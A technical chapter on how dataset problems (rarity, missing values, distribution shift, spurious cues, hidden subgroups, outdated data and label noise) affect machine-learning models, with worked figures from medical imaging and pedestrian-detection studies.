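Suppose a condition occurs in a fraction f of the situations a system will meet, and developers collect n independent examples of those situations. Each example lacks the condition with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them lack it is (1 − f)^n. If f is 1 in 10,000 and n is 20,000, the dataset would contain two examples of the condition on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^20,000, or about 13.5%. The developers would need about 30,000 examples to bring that chance below 5%, and about 46,000 to bring it below 1%.

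The formula is too optimistic for video. If the 20,000 images came from 2,000 clips of ten frames each, and one clip in 10,000 showed the condition, the chance of missing it would be 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. A team should therefore count clips or journeys instead of frames.

One or two examples are usually too few to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the root cause of the safety problem for self-driving cars as the rarity of dangerous events combined with the great variety of driving environments.

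A model's response to a case it has never seen depends on how closely the case resembles its training examples. The SMIRK detector, for example, found a simulated child after training only on adults. Rarity also does not reliably predict which cases a model will get wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, sorted hip fractures by type and checked how many of each a model had found. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of cases. Fractures lower down the bone were rarer, at 5%, yet it found 95.7% of them. But there were only 29 of these, so one more miss would have lowered the figure by more than three percentage points.

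### Missing values

A missing value is a blank in an existing record. Blanks may be random, as when a loose cable drops one reading in fifty, whatever its value. If they are, deleting the incomplete records shrinks the dataset but leaves its proportions much the same.

Other values are missing for a reason. Patients who die soon after reaching intensive care may have no blood results, so developers who delete incomplete records may delete most of these patients. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) excluded 33,251 of 140,904 admissions in Hong Kong, nearly a quarter, because of missing values. A team reviewing such an exclusion should compare the death rates in the deleted and remaining records.

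Filling in missing values correctly requires knowing what they mean. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. One input was the time since the patient's last hospital admission, and a blank meant no recent admission. Software that read the blank as zero would have treated the patient as admitted that day, so the researchers entered three years instead. This was the model's most useful input, so the wrong default could have made its predictions much worse.

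A missing test result can be informative, because doctors tend to order a test when they suspect something. If a hospital changes its ordering habits, a missing result comes to mean something else. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and found that missing inputs became more common. In two of them, the increase was largest in time-sensitive inputs such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. A model trained on nearly complete records has had little chance to learn to handle such gaps.

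### Too much data

Each copy of an example counts separately in training, so ten copies of an image have roughly ten times the influence of one. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (2025) found that duplicates made training less efficient and sometimes lowered accuracy, and that copies brought no significant gain even when spread evenly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that duplicated text also makes language models copy text word for word more often.

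Duplicates do not always matter much. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that 269 validation images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, had near-duplicates in the training set. This is a form of leakage, but removing near-duplicates from the validation set barely changed the measured accuracy.

Adding data from a new source can make a model perform worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then trained them again with X-rays from a second hospital added. They tested both versions on patients from both hospitals and recorded the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons,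 even though the tests included that hospital's patients.

The likely reason is that disease rates differ between hospitals. In one dataset 6.8% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.3% in another. A model that can identify an X-ray's hospital can use it as a clue to the disease. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom this clue would classify correctly and fell for the others.

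When Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of images held constant, the share of failures rose to 51%. This suggests that the larger quantity of data had offset some of the harm from mixing sources. However, the models were weak, with a median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia of only 16%, so the results may not carry over to a model good enough to use.

Irrelevant material is most dangerous when it tends to occur with a particular label. If a car will never drive in snow, snow scenes may only waste labelling time. But if they contain few pedestrians, the detector may learn to treat any white road surface as a sign that nobody is there. Some irrelevant material is easy to remove. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, wanted only front-view X-rays, but two of their three sources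 also included side views, with inconsistent labels. They trained software to separate the two views, and it correctly sorted 289 of 292 test images.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Data is unrepresentative when its distribution differs from the distribution in actual use. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its label. P(x) is how common each kind of input is, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given input. Any of the three can differ between the data and actual use.

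| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Road example | Parameter in a HAZOP | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y\|x) | More night driving than in the training images | Coverage | Collect more night images or give them more weight |
| Label shift | P(y), the class frequencies | P(x\|y), what each class looks like | More cyclists after a city builds cycle lanes | Class proportions | Adjust the model's probabilities |
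| Concept shift | P(y\|x), the relation between input and label | Possibly the inputs | A new rule classes people on electric scooters as vehicles | Label value | Relabel and retrain |

Real changes often combine these types, and authors use the names loosely. For instance, Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean the effect of changing data on a model's performance.

Concept shift can make a model worse than guessing. The usual measure of how well a model ranks cases is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. Models trained before a change in staffing had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 afterwards, which means they usually scored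 callers who hung up below callers who didn't. Models trained on later data reached 0.72 to 0.77.

Adding operational measures to the inputs raised the AUC of one of the older models to 0.715. The relation between inputs and labels may therefore have changed partly because the original inputs left out something important. A team that finds a concept shift should check whether another input would explain it before paying for new labels.

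### Balance against representativeness

Developers often balance the classes so that a model sees enough examples of the rare one, but a balanced dataset can be very misleading about how the model will perform in use.

Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. In a balanced group of 1,000 people, 500 are ill, and the test raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of the group are ill, the same test raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

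Zech and colleagues found a similar drop with a pneumonia model trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays carried the pneumonia label. They set the alarm threshold so that the model caught about 95% of cases at each site. At Mount Sinai, 48.2% of alarms were correct, compared with 1.4% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the rate of pneumonia was 1.2%. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 17.5%. The difference in prevalence accounts for most of the drop in correct alarms, because only about 2% of the NIH alarms would have been correct even if specificity had stayed at 43%.

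A model trained on balanced data also tends to overestimate the probability of the rare class. If only the class frequencies differ between training and use, developers can correct for this. A predicted probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the training data but 1 to 99 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated common ways of balancing data. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), the resulting models strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome. Balancing is still used, and the models in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* systematically overestimated the risk of death. The paper attributes this to aggressive balancing, although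 the test set contained only 13 deaths. The harm depends on the method, since in the call-centre study, giving more weight to the rare class made the probabilities less reliable, but adding synthetic examples of it did not.

Treating the datasets as separate nodes avoids much of the conflict. The training set can be balanced, but the data used to set alarm thresholds and predict false alarms should match the class frequencies in operation. AMLAS verification data would be unsuitable for this because it contains a surplus of difficult cases.

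### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Training favours any feature that reduces errors, whether or not a doctor would consider it relevant.

Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from the NIH alone. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

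To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of its patients had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
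| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal rates clearly raised the model's scores at the training hospitals, and none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The unequal rates may also have made the model worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

In an extreme example from the Covid-19 pandemic, developers of several early detectors took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from published articles and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models' predictive performance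 fell by half on X-rays from other hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Concept shift was plausible because a published X-ray is more likely to show visible signs of Covid-19 than one from a patient who merely tested positive. They counted patients in the new data as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs, but the drop remained. They also swapped the small markers that show left and right between positive and negative images, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

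Testing at another hospital is not a complete safeguard, because a model can pass the test without recognising the disease. The models could also use a patient's position or sex, and these clues may work at the new hospital too.

Later work suggests that careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. The check covered only a few kinds of cue, so the three datasets may contain others. *SHORTKIT-ML* finds that the strength of such cues depends on the institution and its patients as well as on the type of image, so a check on one hospital's X-rays doesn't show that another's are free of them.

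Compton and colleagues discarded images so that each source had the same proportion of positive cases. This often helped, but in some cases the balanced data gave a lower worst-group accuracy than the original data from one hospital or from both.

### Hidden subgroups

A single label can cover several kinds of case, and good average performance can hide failure on one of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They studied a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public set of chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

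The team then labelled the drains and measured performance separately for patients with and without one. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the average mostly reflected treated patients. A hospital would want the model mainly for untreated patients, because they are the ones in danger.

A HAZOP team could have found this defect by applying "part of" to the pneumothorax cases, if someone had thought to divide them by treatment. Reviewing a trained model's errors does not require anyone to list subgroups in advance, but the reviewer has to notice the pattern. Software can help by grouping images that the model represents similarly. In this dataset, drains appeared in 17% of the images in one high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. The same technique did not separate the subgroups well in a set of bone X-rays.

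*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important subgroups do not always match the information developers have about patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in automatic grouping. Training encourages a model to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so its internal representation may lack the differences that would reveal a subgroup.

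### Data that has gone out of date

Kopanitsa measured how the performance of the four clinical systems changed over 18 to 24 months of use. Nobody retrained them or altered their settings. The table compares their performance before deployment and after the first six months.

| System | AUC before | AUC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
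| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated. In the first six months, the deterioration model's slope had already fallen to 0.88, while its AUC had only slipped to 0.81. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

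Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a longer period. They trained their admission model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC in the test period was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the training period, but its forecast of the number of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The error in the training period was close to zero, but that understates the error to expect on new data because the model had been fitted to those years. Retraining every six months reduced the test error to 4.0 beds a day, and retraining every three months was no better.

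In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four types of model on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, and found that 91% of the 128 model-dataset combinations got worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against reading this figure as the share of medical AI tools that will decay. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites models that still predicted hospital deaths effectively after more than a year.

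A model's age alone doesn't reliably predict how much it will decay, partly because models decay at different rates. On one of Vela and colleagues' datasets, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a two-year-old clinical model trained only on the most recent year's records had lost 11.5% of its performance, while one of the same age trained with a method designed to resist drift had lost 2.6%.

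Newer data does not always give better predictions. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and used each model to predict deaths in intensive care in 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with the 2008 data, 0.881 with the 2013 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data. The gap between the last two is small enough to be chance, which suggests that using data four years newer made little difference. Newer data did improve predictions of length of stay fairly steadily.

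The events of those years matter more than the number of years. The admission model had its worst quarter in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of Covid-19. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts early in the pandemic, until the hospital temporarily switched it off. Changes can also be much less visible. In all four of Kopanitsa's systems, worsening calibration was at least three times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with changes in patient demographics. This correlation, from four systems at one organisation, does not prove that the missing inputs made calibration worse.

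"Images more than two years old" is a weaker deviation than "images from before the new crossings". A team should also test the model on data collected after the training data, because a random split mixes old and new examples and can make the model look more robust than it is (*dashi*, 2026).

Discarding old data is also risky. Vela and colleagues found that a weather model trained on three months of data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. "Newer images than planned" would therefore need action if the newest road images all came from one summer.

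Retraining on recent data may also help some people more than others. Davis and colleagues trained models on 2013 surgery records from US veterans' hospitals and followed them until 2023, updating them whenever their overall calibration worsened. Some updates narrowed the performance gaps between racial groups or between men and women, while others widened them. A team that lists retraining as the action for stale data should therefore check the results for each group.

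## When do wrong or missing labels matter?

Even a dataset with the right images from the right places and years can have bad labels. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong, but often depends more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern and whether the test labels contain the same mistakes.

### Seven label deviations

The matrix for the road images covered missing, wrong, misplaced and extra labels. The table below adds three deviations and gives one way each of the seven could affect the model.

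| Deviation | Guideword and parameter | Example | Possible effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | No + label presence | A pedestrian without a box | Treats similar people as background |
| Wrong class | Other than + label value | "Cyclist" on a pedestrian | Confuses the two classes |
| Wrong position or extent | More, less or other than + box | A box that cuts off the legs | Misjudges where people are |
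| Extra label | As well as + label presence | A box on a poster of a person | Raises false alarms |
| Wrong level of detail | Less + label detail | "Pedestrian" on a wheelchair user | Cannot tell the two apart |
| Inconsistent labels | Part of + labelling rule | Only some labellers mark construction workers | Detects such people unreliably |
| Correct label for the wrong question | Other than + thing measured | A billing code instead of a diagnosis | Predicts the billing |

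*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of 18 error types, drawn from interviews with experts on driving systems. Several, such as ambiguous instructions and the lack of a feedback loop, belong in the cause column of a worksheet.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured three of the deviations by paying people to relabel four public image collections. The table gives the errors found as a percentage of the original boxes. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on their class.

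| Dataset | Missing, all objects | Misplaced, all objects | Wrong class, all objects | Missing, clear objects | Misplaced, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

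Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets. That is true when all objects are counted, but among clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Some of KITTI's missing boxes are also in areas that its makers deliberately marked "don't care". A team should still be slow to dismiss small objects, since they can include distant pedestrians.

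Labels at the wrong level of detail are harder to count because each label is correct. *PMMA* (2026) notes that public road datasets put people who use mobility aids in broad classes such as "pedestrian", although these people are more vulnerable than others. Nobody can measure how well a detector finds wheelchair users if the labels don't identify them.

A label is a proxy when it correctly records something other than what developers want to detect. For example, developers who want to detect pneumonia might use hospital billing codes as labels. A pneumonia code may correctly record what the hospital charged for, even if the doctors were treating a suspected pneumonia that turned out to be something else. Checking the codes against the bills would not reveal this problem.

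*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) measured such a gap in tasks for AI systems that repair software. Developers treat a repair as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In an audit that used language models as judges, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that could reject a correct repair. About half of these tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not specify. By a conservative count, 26% of 1,854 repairs that passed their tests were wrong. Tests that could reject a correct repair were present in 74% of the tasks that the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved, so developers could easily mistake a bad label for a hard task.

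### Random, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Researchers call mistakes in labels "label noise". Let x be an example, y its true class, ỹ the label it has been given and K the number of classes. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out three common models:

- **Random noise**, also called uniform or symmetric noise. Every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely, with probability δ/(K − 1).
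- **Class-dependent noise.** The chance of each mistake depends on the true class. A transition matrix T lists the chances, with T_ij = P(ỹ = j | y = i).
- **Instance-dependent noise.** The chance also depends on the example, so the model is P(ỹ | x, y). A blurred cyclist, for instance, is more likely to get the wrong label than a sharp one.

Here is an invented transition matrix for two classes.

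| True class | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cyclist | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If labellers mistake 5% of pedestrians for cyclists and 20% of cyclists for pedestrians, then in images showing 900 pedestrians and 100 cyclists they will mislabel about 45 pedestrians and 20 cyclists. Overall, 6.5% of the labels are wrong. But 45 of the 125 people labelled "cyclist" are pedestrians, so 36% of the "cyclist" labels are wrong.

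The matrix does not show which 20 cyclists have the wrong label. They could be a random selection, or they could all be riding straight towards the camera, with their bicycles hard to see. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), the two error rates must add up to less than 1 for two-class labels to stay informative. Here they add up to 0.25. With instance-dependent noise, however, the condition must hold for every kind of example. If labellers always get oncoming cyclists wrong, the condition fails for those cyclists, and collecting more images with the same mistake won't help.

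### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) give the best-known evidence that wrong labels do little harm. They added many randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones, trained networks on the combined set, and tested them on clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels added per correct one | Accuracy |
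|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 10 | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | Over 70%, counting an answer as right if the true class is among the top five |

The MNIST result is less surprising given that the correct digit is still the most common label. A random label is right one time in ten, so with one correct label and 100 random ones, about 11 are correct and each wrong digit appears about 10 times. When Rolnick and colleagues skewed the errors towards particular digits, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one.

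The design made noise easier to tolerate in two ways. Adding noise never reduced the number of correct labels, whereas a real mistake replaces one. The wrong labels could also depend on an image's class, but never on the image itself. Even so, the networks needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 with ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 with fifty.

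Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, gave 20% of the MNIST training images wrong labels and varied how these mistakes were distributed. The network still reached about 100% accuracy when the mistakes were spread at random, but only about 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar images.

Drory and colleagues argue that a network tends to predict the most common label among the training images that resemble the new one. Suppose a test image has 11 close neighbours, there are two classes, and each neighbour has an independent 20% chance of a wrong label. The chance that most of them, six or more, have the wrong label is only about 1.2%. But if an annotator marks every poodle as a cat, as in their example, all the neighbours of a new poodle have the wrong label.

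Theory supports this. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculates that an ideal classifier with K classes can tolerate random label noise at rates up to (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. If all the mislabeled examples in each class get the same wrong label, the limit can be as low as 50%. On small artificial datasets, noise that depended on the example significantly lowered accuracy at rates of 10% and 20%. Mislabeling examples that clearly belonged to their class did the most harm, because it can create a boundary where there should be none.

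Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, found a similar but milder difference in medical images. They took 500 heart ultrasound images in which experts had outlined three structures, then added errors by leaving outlines incomplete, distorting the edges or merging two structures, either at random or always in the same way. Systematic errors did more damage than random ones, which had surprisingly little effect, but an ordinary network still performed well in some tests where up to half the images had systematic errors.

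These results are compatible because the harm depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones among similar examples. A HAZOP team should therefore ask how the mistakes arose before it judges a 5% error rate. Random slips by tired labellers may do little harm, but one misread instruction could lead them to mislabel every example of a rare case.

### Missing and misplaced boxes

Object detection labels can be wrong in more ways than naming the wrong class. In *Universal Noise Annotation*, Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) added four kinds of random error to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

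| Error in 20% of labels | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | – |
| Wrong class | 35.0 | −2.4 |
| Misplaced box | 35.4 | −2.0 |
| Missing box | 36.1 | −1.3 |
| Box on nothing | 36.5 | −0.9 |
| All four, each at 20% | 26.6 | −10.8 |

The combined loss is well above 6.6 points, the sum of the separate losses. A worksheet that considers one deviation at a time could therefore underestimate the loss when a dataset has several.

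The ranking of the errors is less reliable. *FMG-Det* (2025) cites earlier work in which misplaced boxes did far more harm than wrong classes. The difference may come from how far the researchers moved the boxes, since Ryoo and colleagues thought previous simulations were too severe.

Random deletion probably also understates the harm of missing boxes, because real omissions have a pattern. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators mostly overlook small, partly hidden or crowded objects. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), training may not only lose an unmarked person as an example but also use that person as an example of background.

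Correcting the labels in a real dataset can make a large difference. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) corrected the training labels of KAIST, a pedestrian dataset, including adding people the annotators had missed. The detector's miss rate fell from 11.63% to 7.45%.

The size of a training box can affect errors that seem unrelated to it. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports that shrinking the boxes for one disease, botrytis, to a quarter of their area cut false botrytis alarms on pictures of other plants by 84%. The paper describes the effect as specific to the altered class, but false alarms for a second disease also fell by 44%. A team that listed only "poorly placed boxes" as a consequence would have missed both changes.

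### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels change what developers believe about a model, but not the model itself. Suppose there are two classes, the model's true accuracy is a, and a fraction ρ of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. A prediction is counted as correct when it and the label are both right or both wrong, because with two classes they then match.

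Measured accuracy = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ

With a = 98% and ρ = 3%, this is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 95.1%. A perfect model would score 97%, so no model could be expected to pass a 99% requirement on this test. Label errors affect comparisons between models less. A model with a true accuracy of 96% would score about 93.2%, so the better model would still score higher.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that the independence assumption generally does not hold. The 98% model would score 99% if all its errors fell on wrongly labelled examples, and 95% if none did. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives bounds on the true error rate for such cases.

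Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious examples, and five paid workers reviewed each one selected for checking. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. For ImageNet it was about 6%, or 2,916 images, though the workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of these.

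Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but it almost reversed their ranking on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes.

To see when label errors would matter, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images from the test set until images with corrected labels made up a larger share of it. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share rose from about 3% to 9%. So small error rates need not change which model looks best, but a company with messier data could choose the wrong model.

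### Mistakes that training and test labels share

The worst case for a tester is a mistake that appears in both the training and test labels. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them seated, and annotators overlooked everyone seated in both the training and test images. The detector therefore learns to ignore seated people. It finds 940 of the 950 standing pedestrians and none of the seated ones. Its measured detection rate is 98.9%, but its true rate is 94%.

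A second detector that also found 45 of the seated people would be safer, but its measured detection rate would be no higher and the test would count 45 extra false alarms. Developers who trusted the test would choose the first detector.

Something similar seems to have happened with KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on the original labels and again on their own fuller labels. The average precision of YOLOv8-L, which was trained on KITTI's labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The rankings therefore changed on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues describe them as largely stable across their datasets. Some of the change reflects the "don't care" areas rather than labelling mistakes.

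Seated people can also be missing from a test by design. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) labelled seated people, who made up 5% of the people in their images, but excluded them from both training and scoring for pedestrian detection. This decision is documented, unlike an unwritten habit among annotators, so a HAZOP team could find it and ask whether the car needs to detect seated people.

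Misplaced boxes can also stay hidden because the usual test accepts a detection if the overlap between the detected and labelled boxes is at least half of their combined area. This test would not reveal the systematic offset that *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found in the labels of a well-known pedestrian dataset.

A separate team of labellers will not solve the problem if it follows the same guidelines. A useful check would be to give a few hundred images to people who haven't seen the guidelines and ask them to mark everybody the car must not hit.

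### How to find label errors

**Repeat annotation** means having several people label the same example. For each class of object, Penquitt and colleagues had three annotators in turn search each image for anything still unmarked. Two more drew or corrected the boxes, and at least eleven voted on the class. The project took 5,000 hours of paid work. When experts checked samples of the new labels, 3.8% to 11.6% of the visible objects were still missing, compared with 11.1% to 41.5% before.

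Extra annotators help little if they tend to make the same mistake. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) simulated labelling ten times and found that instance-dependent noise kept corrupting the same examples. Annotators' answers also depend on how they are asked. Penquitt and colleagues found that, in COCO's kitchen images, annotators' support for a class was about 17 percentage points higher when it was suggested to them.

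**Agreement statistics** summarise how often annotators give the same answer. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 10% of people cyclists, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A high kappa shows that annotators are consistent but not that they are right, because two annotators who both ignore seated pedestrians agree perfectly about them. If the annotators compare only existing boxes, an overlooked person doesn't enter the calculation.

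**Confident learning** uses a model to find suspicious labels. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, which Northcutt and colleagues used for their test sets. It has four steps:

1. Train a model and obtain its predicted probabilities for examples that it did not train on.
2. Use these to estimate how often each combination of given label and true class occurs.
3. Add up the combinations that do not match, which gives an estimated number of errors.
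4. Flag that many examples, starting with those where the given label's probability is furthest below that of the best alternative.

Step 2 assumes class-dependent noise. The method also relies on the model disagreeing with the wrong label, so it is likely to miss a mistake the model has learned. On average, only 51% of the flagged labels that workers checked were wrong. In a sample of ImageNet images, experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. But the method had flagged only 11% of the images, so roughly three quarters of the problems were in images it had not flagged.

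Some methods for finding label errors in object detection datasets, such as the one in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), examine only existing boxes, so they miss objects that annotators overlooked. Others compare the labels with a detector's output. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), one such method typically found over 90% of missing and extra boxes after researchers added errors to 5% of the labels.

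Real mistakes are harder to find than simulated ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods on the errors in their four datasets, and all three did worse than listing a detector's unmatched boxes in order of confidence. Even at its best cutoff, that list contained only 51% of the errors in COCO, and 62% of its entries were not errors. A team can use the list to decide which images to recheck first, but not to show that the remaining labels are correct.

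### When experts disagree

When classes exclude each other and an example contains enough information to decide between them, at least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* expresses the common view that this is true whenever two labels for one example conflict, but workers thought that both suggested labels fitted 597 of the disputed ImageNet pictures. Experts who reviewed a sample spent over a minute on each picture on average and initially agreed on 77%. They settled the rest by discussion, which doesn't prove that only one label was reasonable.

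An unclear labelling rule needs a different remedy from an unclear image. If annotators disagree about whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, someone can decide, change the guidelines and have the images relabelled. But a new rule will not help annotators see what a dark shape 80 metres away is.

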